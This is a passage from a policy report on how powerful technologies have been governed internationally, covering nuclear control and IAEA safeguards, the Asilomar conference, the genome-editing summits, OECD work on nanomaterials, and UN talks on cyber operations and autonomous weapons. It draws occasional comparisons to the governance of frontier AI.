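The consultants also wrote that the line between dangerous and safe work "will not stay fixed", and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. Some of their own judgments were soon out of date. They classed certain power reactors as fairly safe if the fuel was "denatured", meaning mixed with other isotopes that made it useless for a bomb until someone separated them. Three months later the American negotiator was warning that the public overestimated this protection. They also thought that nobody would reproduce the sun's fusion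 reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States did so in a bomb in 1952. Control of uranium would still have covered that weapon, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

The plan had large gaps. The consultants did not say how the Authority would vote, how violators would be punished, or when the United States would stop making bombs. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

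### The breakdown at the United Nations

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June 1946, kept most of the Authority but added penalties. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, but Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

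Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states banning atomic weapons first and discussing controls afterwards. He also refused any limit on the veto, which protected the Soviet Union in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority.

The sociologist Edward Shils criticized both the Soviet and American delegations in his 1948 essay *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*. The Soviet delegation arrived without a worked-out position and often stalled while it waited for instructions. In February 1947 Gromyko submitted an amendment that accepted international management of atomic plants, and two weeks later he denounced the same idea as "thoroughly vicious". Baruch, the American delegate, refused to soften his wording on the veto, though several friendly delegations wanted him to. The Canadian delegate,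 General McNaughton, argued that using force against a great power would mean war whether or not it had cast a veto. If McNaughton was right, the clause Baruch insisted on had little practical value.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

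The Soviet archives suggest that a more flexible negotiator would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up American bombs either. The realist argument fits this case much better than it fits the ozone treaties. Soviet delegates had joined a unanimous expert finding that international control was technically feasible, but their government did not change its position. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a review of the years 1944 to 1951, concludes that radical schemes of control can attract broad but tenuous support.

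The Soviet Union offered its own scheme in June 1947, under which international inspectors would normally visit only the plants that governments had declared. Shils objected that such inspectors would hardly ever see anything suspicious. Two decades later most governments accepted much the same limit on inspections.

### A smaller agency

By December 1953 Britain and the Soviet Union also had the bomb. That month, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. The proposal did not require anyone to disarm, which is probably why governments could negotiate it. The Soviet Union was sceptical but eventually joined the talks, partly because it did not want the United States to dominate civil nuclear energy.

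The IAEA's safeguards are its checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agency's founding treaty, its statute, took effect on 29 July 1957 and gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and to any person whose work involves the material. But these powers apply only to projects the agency assists, or where governments ask it to inspect. Uranium was plentiful and the United States supplied its partners directly, so for several years the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", in the words of Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the statute and then spent 25 years on the agency's staff.

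The agency's first safeguards agreement, in January 1959, covered one small Japanese reactor and its fuel. Several members of the agency's Board of Governors fought hard against even this, according to Fischer (2007). Soviet delegates compared safeguards to a spider's web for catching developing countries, India and its allies feared for their young nuclear programmes, and some West European governments wanted to protect their own regional inspectorate. The Board approved a general system in 1961, but only with tight limits on the inspectors. They had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection. The host government chose their airport and route, and could have officials accompany them everywhere.

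### Reactors and seats

The agency outgrew this weak position because its members got something in return. Its statute gave it two jobs: spreading peaceful nuclear technology and checking that nobody used its help for military purposes. Developing countries could ask for training, equipment and fuel, and the agency may not attach political or other conditions that conflict with the statute. In 1971, when safeguards were about to become much more expensive, members also agreed to shield poorer countries from most of the extra cost.

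Exporters provided the larger inducement to accept safeguards. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and every agreement required safeguards. In the 1960s it began transferring to the IAEA the work of checking its exports. According to Fischer, India and other developing countries accepted the agency's inspectors only once it was clear that they could not otherwise get American technology. The agency's own aid programme made membership attractive but would probably not have been enough to get inspectors into reactors.

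The other bargain concerned the 35-member Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any region that the ten leave out. The full membership elects the rest by region. Leading nuclear countries and regional powers such as India can therefore count on a seat, but no country has a veto. Most decisions need only a simple majority. This matters for adaptation because the drafters left the methods of inspection to the Board, which could replace the 1961 system without amending the statute.

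Changing the Board is harder. An amendment to the statute takes effect only after two thirds of members have ratified it, and it then binds every member. Members agreed in 1970 to enlarge the Board from 25 seats to 34, and the change took effect in 1973. They agreed on another enlargement in October 1999, and in 2024 the IAEA was still asking governments to accept it. IMO, the shipping agency, has the same difficulty amending its founding treaty.

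### Comprehensive safeguards

In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly began to support safeguards. Fischer lists several likely reasons, including the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis and the quarrel with China, but he gives most weight to Soviet fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. With both superpowers in favour, the Board had rules for almost every type of plant by 1968. The rules still covered only particular reactors and shipments, so a country could accept inspection of an imported reactor and build another without telling anyone.

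The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, closed that gap for the states that joined. It required every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, but exempted the five states that already had the bomb. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to competitors in countries that were not inspected. The treaty would have achieved little without these two, so the Board gave way to many of their demands when it approved the new system in 1971. Inspectors would check only the material that a government declared, and would normally see only "strategic points" agreed beforehand. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

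The 1971 system was thus far broader than the one before it, and also had a serious weakness that its designers accepted knowingly.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in October 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium in other buildings on the site, to which the inspectors had no routine access. One method used large electromagnets. The United States had used it during the Second World War and dropped it as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for it.

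After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA far wider inspection rights in Iraq than it had anywhere else. In June, its inspectors photographed trucks removing magnets from Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In 1995, they learned that after invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to extract enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build a bomb before the next inspections could reveal the loss. The existing safeguards had therefore missed the undeclared programme entirely, and the declared material was less secure than it had seemed.

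The agency made some changes quickly by using powers it already had. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. It also asked governments to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously they could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 the secretariat began a reform programme, named 93+2 because it was supposed to take two years. By 1995 the Board had endorsed a set of measures that needed no new legal authority, such as wiping surfaces in declared plants and analysing the dust for traces of secret work.

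The rest required governments' consent, and negotiations lasted until 15 May 1997, when the Board adopted the Model Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2021), an American non-profit organisation, notes that states negotiate their own versions with the agency but that the main measures stay the same.

| | Comprehensive safeguards (1971) | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
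| What a state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, manufacture of enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
| Where inspectors normally go | Agreed strategic points | Any place on a nuclear site, and other locations to resolve a question |
| Notice | 24 hours for the most sensitive plants, a week for others | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site |

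A government may shield commercial or military secrets during a visit, by covering equipment for instance, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. Under these rules the agency could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha. A programme hidden at a site nobody suspected would still be hard to find.

Each state must accept the protocol separately because its safeguards agreement is a treaty between that state and the agency, which the Board cannot change by adopting a model protocol. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to have a safeguards agreement but does not mention a protocol, so accepting one is voluntary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says some states accept one to meet conditions that other states impose.

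The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows that states have brought their protocols into force at very different speeds. Australia signed in September 1997, and its protocol was in force by December. Austria's took effect in April 2004. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, but Algeria signed it only in 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols in force. Brazil and Egypt were among those without one.

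The model text came six years after the discovery in Iraq, twice as long as the parties to the Montreal Protocol needed to turn new ozone findings into a binding phase-out. After 28 years, a quarter of the states with safeguards still had no obligation to accept the wider inspections. The Additional Protocol also takes time to produce results where it applies. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

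### North Korea and Iran

The agency's improved methods helped it detect a discrepancy in North Korea's account of its plutonium. In 1992 the government said that it had separated a small amount on one occasion. Inspectors analysed samples and found signs that it had done so several times. When the agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported the case to the Security Council, which only urged North Korea to cooperate.

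A 1994 agreement with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme for some years. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned briefly from 2007 to 2009. One of the IAEA's tasks, according to its *Safeguards in 2025*, is to maintain "enhanced readiness to return" if North Korea asks.

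Iran has stayed in the treaty but stopped applying the later reforms. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. In 2007 it stopped following the rule on early design information, though the agency says a state cannot drop that rule on its own.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attack. By November the agency's inspectors were back at many undamaged sites, but IAEA (2025) reported that it still needed access to the bombed ones and to Iran's enriched uranium. A year later inspectors had less access. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that their only visits in the latest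 quarter were to the Bushehr power station. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had not let anyone inspect it. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador replied at the November Board meeting that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state-run Press TV. The attacks do not cancel Iran's obligation. But attackers struck nuclear sites again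 in the war that began in February 2026, and Iran has reason to fear that fully disclosing where its uranium is would help them choose targets. The safeguards system is based on the assumption that a government gains some security by showing inspectors what it has.

The Iranian case also tests Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto. When the Security Council endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, it agreed that earlier UN sanctions would return automatically if a party to the deal complained and the Council did not vote to keep them lifted. A permanent member could use its veto to force their return but not to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and declared the sanctions back in force a month later, over Russian and Chinese objections. In November 2026, the three governments and the United States were still pressing Iran to let inspectors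 into the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

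## Expert conferences on gene technology and nanotechnology

Governments had to negotiate treaties to limit CFCs and to let inspectors into reactors. Scientists and regulators have sometimes tried a lighter method, in which experts meet, agree on what is safe, and leave enforcement to others. They have used it for recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), editing the genes of human embryos, and nanotechnology, with very different results.

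### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other Californian researchers had found a splicing method that almost any good laboratory could use, so Berg's restraint was no longer enough to prevent such experiments.

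In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the letter also called for a meeting of "involved scientists from throughout the world".

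As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. It was short, and they lost little except time. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* notes that the techniques had no practical application yet, so no company lost sales.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were American molecular biologists, and the rest came from about a dozen other countries, including the Soviet Union. The five organisers were all working biologists, according to the list *Organizing Committee for the International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They invited a few lawyers and some journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Environmental groups, laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had no representatives. David Baltimore,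 one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings from the discussion.

The remaining issue was laboratory safety, on which the participants at first disagreed sharply. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, proposed that researchers could supplement the laboratory's walls and air filters by using bacteria so weakened that they would die outside it. On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists might have to pay damages if someone fell ill, which seems to have made the participants take the issue more seriously. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone voted for it the next morning.

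The statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with precautions. Splicing DNA between bacteria that exchange genes in nature needed only ordinary good practice. Work with DNA from animal viruses needed safety cabinets, a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than the corridor, and weakened bacteria. The most dangerous permitted work also needed airlocks and showers. The statement ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as cloning genes from highly dangerous microbes. The participants also agreed that precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge of the risks improved.

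### How NIH gave the rules force

NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended. In June 1976 the agency issued its *Guidelines*, which were modeled on the conference's containment rules, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The *Guidelines* had four grades of laboratory and three grades of weakened bacteria, and a higher grade of one could partly make up for a lower grade of the other. For example, someone cloning random pieces of primate DNA could use the strictest laboratory with a weakened strain, or the next strictest with a strain whose weakness other researchers had confirmed in animal tests.

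NIH could enforce the *Guidelines* by withholding money, though it is not a regulator and could not fine or prosecute anyone. Researchers had to follow the *Guidelines* as a condition of their grants, and each university had to appoint a biosafety committee to check compliance. Under later versions, a university that committed a violation could also lose its NIH money for other recombinant DNA work. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. NIH was able to withdraw some of his grants even though the treatment took place abroad. A treaty would have struggled to deal with a case involving an American doctor and patients in two other countries.

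The rules did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered them, but passed none. Many companies complied voluntarily. Other countries adopted the American rules or Britain's separate system through their own research councils and ministries. Asilomar therefore supplied a common standard that only national bodies enforced.

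### How NIH loosened them

Later evidence was mostly reassuring. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* had been in culture for so long that inserted DNA could not plausibly turn it into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also tested the risk directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

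NIH published proposed changes for comment, took its committee's advice, and decided. Revised *Guidelines* took effect in January 1979, about a year and a half after Falmouth, exempting several classes of experiment and lowering the precautions for many others. In January 1980 NIH moved most work with the standard strain to the lowest level of precautions. Baltimore helped to propose making the system voluntary, which NIH considered two years later. It simplified the system but kept it compulsory.

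NIH took a year and a half, half as long as the ozone treaties needed for CFCs, but its task was easier. It was one agency, it needed no other government's consent, and it was relaxing rules that the people who had to follow them wanted relaxed.

There is less evidence on whether NIH could tighten its rules. It extended its review to human gene therapy in the 1980s. After Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999, officials discovered that researchers running similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to NIH. The agency then strengthened the reporting rules. So NIH could tighten its rules when it had to, but for years the threat of losing funding had not made researchers report most serious adverse events promptly.

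### The summits on human genome editing

In the 2010s researchers began using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Changing genes in a patient's blood or liver affects only that patient, while changing them in an embryo that becomes a child also affects that child's descendants. Specialists call the latter heritable editing. Baltimore had set this subject aside, among others, in 1975. He later chaired the committee for the first International Summit on Human Genome Editing, which national science academies from the United States, Britain and China held in Washington in December 2015.

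The committee said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that a proposed use was appropriate. The academies agreed to keep meeting.

On 25 November 2018, two days before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the journalist Antonio Regalado reported that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had been trying to produce gene-edited babies. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists pointed out that the edits did not match the natural mutation that gives resistance, and that doctors already had safe ways to protect the children of fathers with HIV. The summit's committee called the work irresponsible. It also said it was time to define a rigorous path towards proper clinical trials, which some critics thought an odd response to a scandal.

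Several American scientists knew something of the plan but had no obvious place to report it. Chinese investigators said He Jiankui had raised the money himself and evaded supervision, so no funder could stop him. A Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

The World Health Organization (WHO) appointed an expert committee within weeks of He Jiankui's announcement. In 2021 the committee published a non-binding framework for governments, along with non-binding recommendations that included a registry of trials and a confidential way to report unsafe research. A registry could help, since Regalado found He Jiankui's trial in a Chinese registry, but the trial had been registered only in the month of the announcement, after the twins were born.

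The third summit took place in London in March 2023, more than seven years after the Washington summit, with some 400 people attending. *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, recounts that participants were emailed the organisers' closing statement before the chair read it aloud. Participants at Asilomar had voted on their closing statement. In the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), the organisers praised progress in treating patients but concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". The necessary safety standards had not been met, and governance frameworks were "not in place", as Wits University (2023) reported.

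National laws are now the main restraint on heritable gene editing. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues looked at 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, also forbids heritable editing in the roughly thirty states that have joined it. Since late 2015, the US Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering any trial of heritable editing.

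By June 2026 scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, and others feared that more would rush to follow, according to *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026). Origin Genomics, a New York company, is trying to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, so NIH does not fund this kind of work and cannot attach conditions to it.

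### The nanotechnology dialogue

Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at a scale of billionths of a metre, where substances can behave in new ways. In June 2004 the US National Science Foundation invited officials and experts from 25 countries and the European Union to Alexandria, Virginia, to discuss how to develop nanotechnology responsibly. Soft Machines' *An international dialogue on the responsible development of nanotechnology* describes the invitees as science administrators, mostly from developed countries.

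The participants came in a personal capacity and could not commit their governments. The Americans disagreed about what was needed. Mihail Roco, who had convened the meeting, proposed an international consultative board, while John Marburger, the president's science adviser, told the same audience that existing American law was broad enough to cover the hazards. According to the meeting's report, *International Dialogue on Responsible Research and Development of Nanotechnology* (2004), no participant knew of a government that was considering a moratorium, and some warned that governments would be reluctant to create a new institution.

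Participants also could not agree on what nanotechnology was. Some saw it as ordinary chemistry with better instruments, while others thought it needed new rules because of its new properties. Many said it was not a single technology. One participant proposed a code of conduct, which led to questions about how to define human dignity and how companies could share safety data without giving away trade secrets.

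The participants agreed to form a preparatory group to plan further dialogue. The group had no budget or permanent staff, because each party would pay its own costs and the rotating chair would supply the secretariat. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, objected in *26 Governments Tiptoe Toward Global Nano Governance* (2004) that governments could no longer claim to be acting early, since hundreds of products were already on sale.

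Further meetings followed in Tokyo in 2006 and Brussels in 2008. Rejeski's *Comment One on A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2008) reports that participants had by then spent four years on a fairly simple code of conduct without reaching a binding code or agreement. The European Commission issued a voluntary code for researchers in Europe in 2008, but the dialogue produced no lasting institution.

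### The OECD's test methods

The Alexandria participants had also listed practical tasks, such as agreeing on names for materials and on ways to assess their risks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, took up much of the work on risk assessment. In 2006 it created a Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials under its existing chemicals programme.

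That programme already had a way to give its technical work legal effect. The OECD's *Towards Tailored Safety Testing Methods for Nanomaterials* explains that the organisation has written guidelines for testing chemicals since 1981, and that these form part of a binding decision on the mutual acceptance of data. If a company tests a chemical by an agreed method in a properly run laboratory, regulators in the other participating countries must accept the results. This saves companies from paying for repeat tests and gives each regulator data it can use. The OECD could add a new method for nanomaterials to this system without a new treaty.

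The working party first went through the existing guidelines. Many were usable, but some were inadequate because laboratories could not yet reliably measure, dose or track such small particles, according to the OECD's preliminary review. For example, particles may clump in water, so that a test animal receives a different dose from the one intended. In 2012, the OECD issued guidance on preparing samples. *Sample preparation now (2025) and then* (Rasmussen, Handy and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from thirteen years of its use.

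In 2013 the OECD's governing council recommended that governments apply their existing chemicals laws to nanomaterials, using test guidelines adapted where necessary. All 38 OECD members now adhere to this recommendation, as do Argentina, Brazil and Bulgaria. The European Union has required specific safety data on nanomaterials under its chemicals law since 2020, and companies use OECD methods to produce much of this data.

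Progress has been slow. In 2013 the United States proposed a guideline on how fast nanomaterials dissolve, and it was still a draft when the OECD invited comments in autumn 2025, according to the OECD's *Draft Test Guideline on Determination of the Solubility and Dissolution Rate* (2025). Two other guidelines came out in July 2026, one for measuring how much dust a powder gives off, according to the National Law Review's *OECD Issues Two New Test Guidelines for Nanomaterials* (2026). Governments can use the dust test to compare powders, but they must still decide for themselves how much dust a worker may breathe, a harder question that the OECD has avoided. Most developing countries have no seat in the working party.

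### Money, a defined task and a body to do it

In the successful cases, somebody could withhold something the regulated people wanted, whether a grant or access to a market. NIH paid for most of the American laboratories that worked with recombinant DNA, whereas He Jiankui funded his own work. The OECD gives out no research grants, but its methods matter because companies need regulators to accept their data. Control of research funding does not by itself explain the different results, since many of the people at Alexandria also ran public research budgets. Governments were spending more than 3.5 billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, and some participants suggested that funders should require every project to assess its risks. The funders could have imposed such a condition but had not agreed on one. Most frontier AI companies do not depend on public research grants, so a rule modelled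 on NIH's would not reach them.

Having a concrete technical task seems to have mattered more. The Asilomar participants had to decide which experiments needed which precautions, and the OECD's experts had to decide whether a given test worked on very small particles. Researchers can check answers to both questions by experiment and correct them later. The genome summits faced similar questions about safety, but also had to consider whether parents should be able to change their descendants' genes, which no experiment can settle. The nanotechnology dialogue never narrowed its subject enough to have such a task.

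The third advantage was a body ready to take over the work. NIH already had an advisory committee before Asilomar began, and the OECD had a chemicals programme with 25 years of experience. WHO also had an expert committee, but it has no authority over clinics or laboratories, and an existing body helps only if it already has power over the people concerned.

### Whether experts narrow the agenda

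In 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference, Senator Edward Kennedy said that the scientists had been making public policy in private, on matters well beyond their technical competence. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha extended this criticism to gene editing in their 2015 essay *CRISPR Democracy*, arguing that experts who define the problem as one of safety have already decided what the public may discuss. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors gene technology, similarly complained that speakers at the London summit discussed how to edit embryos but hardly asked why anyone should. The public had a larger part in nanotechnology at first. *Empowering citizens in international governance of nanotechnologies* (Malsch, Subramanian and colleagues, 2015) describes about a decade of open dialogue, after which standards bodies and expert committees took over setting norms, "typically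 behind closed doors".

Berg replied in a 2008 *Nature* article that Asilomar succeeded partly because it kept to safety. If the meeting had also tried to cover ethics and weapons in a few days, it might well have ended without agreement. The nanotechnology dialogue offers some support for this, since it covered nearly every issue and settled very little.

The reply does less to justify leaving the public out. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, most without scientific training, to study the matter. After months of hearings, the panel let the work continue under the NIH rules with a few additions. The residents could evidently handle a technical question, and their approval probably did more to calm the city than another statement by biologists would have.

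The subjects that the Asilomar conference set aside remained problems. While its participants were discussing laboratory accidents, the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. A conference of biologists could hardly have stopped that. Heritable editing is a fairer test of what such conferences can achieve, because scientists returned to it. In 2015 they made broad consensus in society a condition for going ahead, but they did not say who would judge whether it existed.

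## United Nations talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons

Researchers lost little by pausing recombinant DNA work for a few months. States have more to lose from limits on cyber operations, which their armed forces already conduct, and on autonomous weapons, which they are developing. The United Nations has handled both subjects largely through groups of governmental experts, who speak for their states and adopt a report only if none of them objects. The cyber talks began in 2004 and the weapons talks in 2014, long enough ago to show how this consensus rule affects the reports.

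### The cyber expert groups

Russia put the security of information technology on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998. The first expert group, from 15 countries, met in 2004 and 2005 but failed to agree on a report. In 2013 a later group of 15 experts, including those from the United States, Russia and China, agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of 20 agreed on eleven voluntary norms.

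Under several of the norms, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations. It also should not attack the emergency teams that deal with cyber incidents in other countries. Other norms concern cooperation, including answering requests for help and reporting software flaws responsibly.

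In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report. That same month hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies responsibility. A Russian expert had helped to write the report's norm on infrastructure. The UN had no procedure for establishing who was responsible, so the norm served mainly as a text for other governments to cite when they accused Russia.

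The next group, with 25 members, failed to agree on a report in June 2017. The United States and its allies wanted the report to name the bodies of law that apply to cyber operations, including the right of self-defence and international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would legitimise turning cyberspace into a battlefield, and by most accounts Russia and China also resisted the wording.

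In 2018 the two sides took rival resolutions to the General Assembly, which passed both. Russia's resolution set up a working group open to every UN member, while the American one renewed the expert group. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021. The expert group settled part of the 2017 dispute by noting that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict and adding that this does not encourage conflict. Some of the objectors may have been persuaded, in Risse's sense, but the added sentence also let each government keep its own view.

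### The Global Mechanism

A second working group ran from 2021 to July 2025 and agreed at its end to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. France, Egypt and others had wanted a standing programme to help states apply the existing norms, while Russia had wanted a body that would work towards a treaty. The compromise is a single forum for all UN members, with a mandate to discuss threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with weak defences. It has a plenary session every year, a review conference every five years and two thematic groups, one on specific challenges and one on building countries' capacity.

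The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so any state can block a new norm or a change to the forum itself. A single state can also object to the attendance of a company or campaign group that lacks UN accreditation. This handicaps the forum, because private firms run most of the networks and discover many of the attacks.

States gave themselves until March 2026 to hold the new forum's organisational session, which had to come before any substantive work, so the forum can be judged only on its design and on what preceded it. The process has adapted its own form, growing from 15 experts to the whole UN membership and then becoming permanent. Governments have also updated their shared description of the threats, adding ransomware and the misuse of AI. The rules have hardly changed, though experts explained the eleven norms in more detail in 2021. The list was the same in 2025 as in 2015,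 and every norm on it is still voluntary.

The UN's cybercrime talks used a different decision rule. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, over American and European opposition, to start work on a treaty. The negotiating committee could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and in its last session majorities voted down Iranian attempts to delete human-rights clauses. The Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024. Critics fear that repressive governments will misuse its surveillance powers. Crime is also an easier subject than espionage or sabotage by states, since every government wants to catch thieves. Still, the negotiators finished in five years, and no single country could block the text.

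### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework convention with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before armies had used it. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to repeat that success.

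The parties have expanded the mandate of the talks in small steps. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* and the official documents United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) record these steps.

| Year of decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the technology at informal expert meetings, held from 2014 to 2016 |
| 2016 | Continue in a formal group of governmental experts |
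| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In its statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the United States delegation called the principles the foundation of the group's work and proposed to spell out what they require.

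From 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the "rolling text" from one session to the next. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opened with a warning that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft. A year later more than 70 states supported doing so, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a research group close to the campaign for a treaty.

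The consensus rule also slowed the annual meetings that supervise the experts. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reported that the November 2024 meeting was only informal because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure without new limits on observers. The parties kept the 2025 meeting to 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

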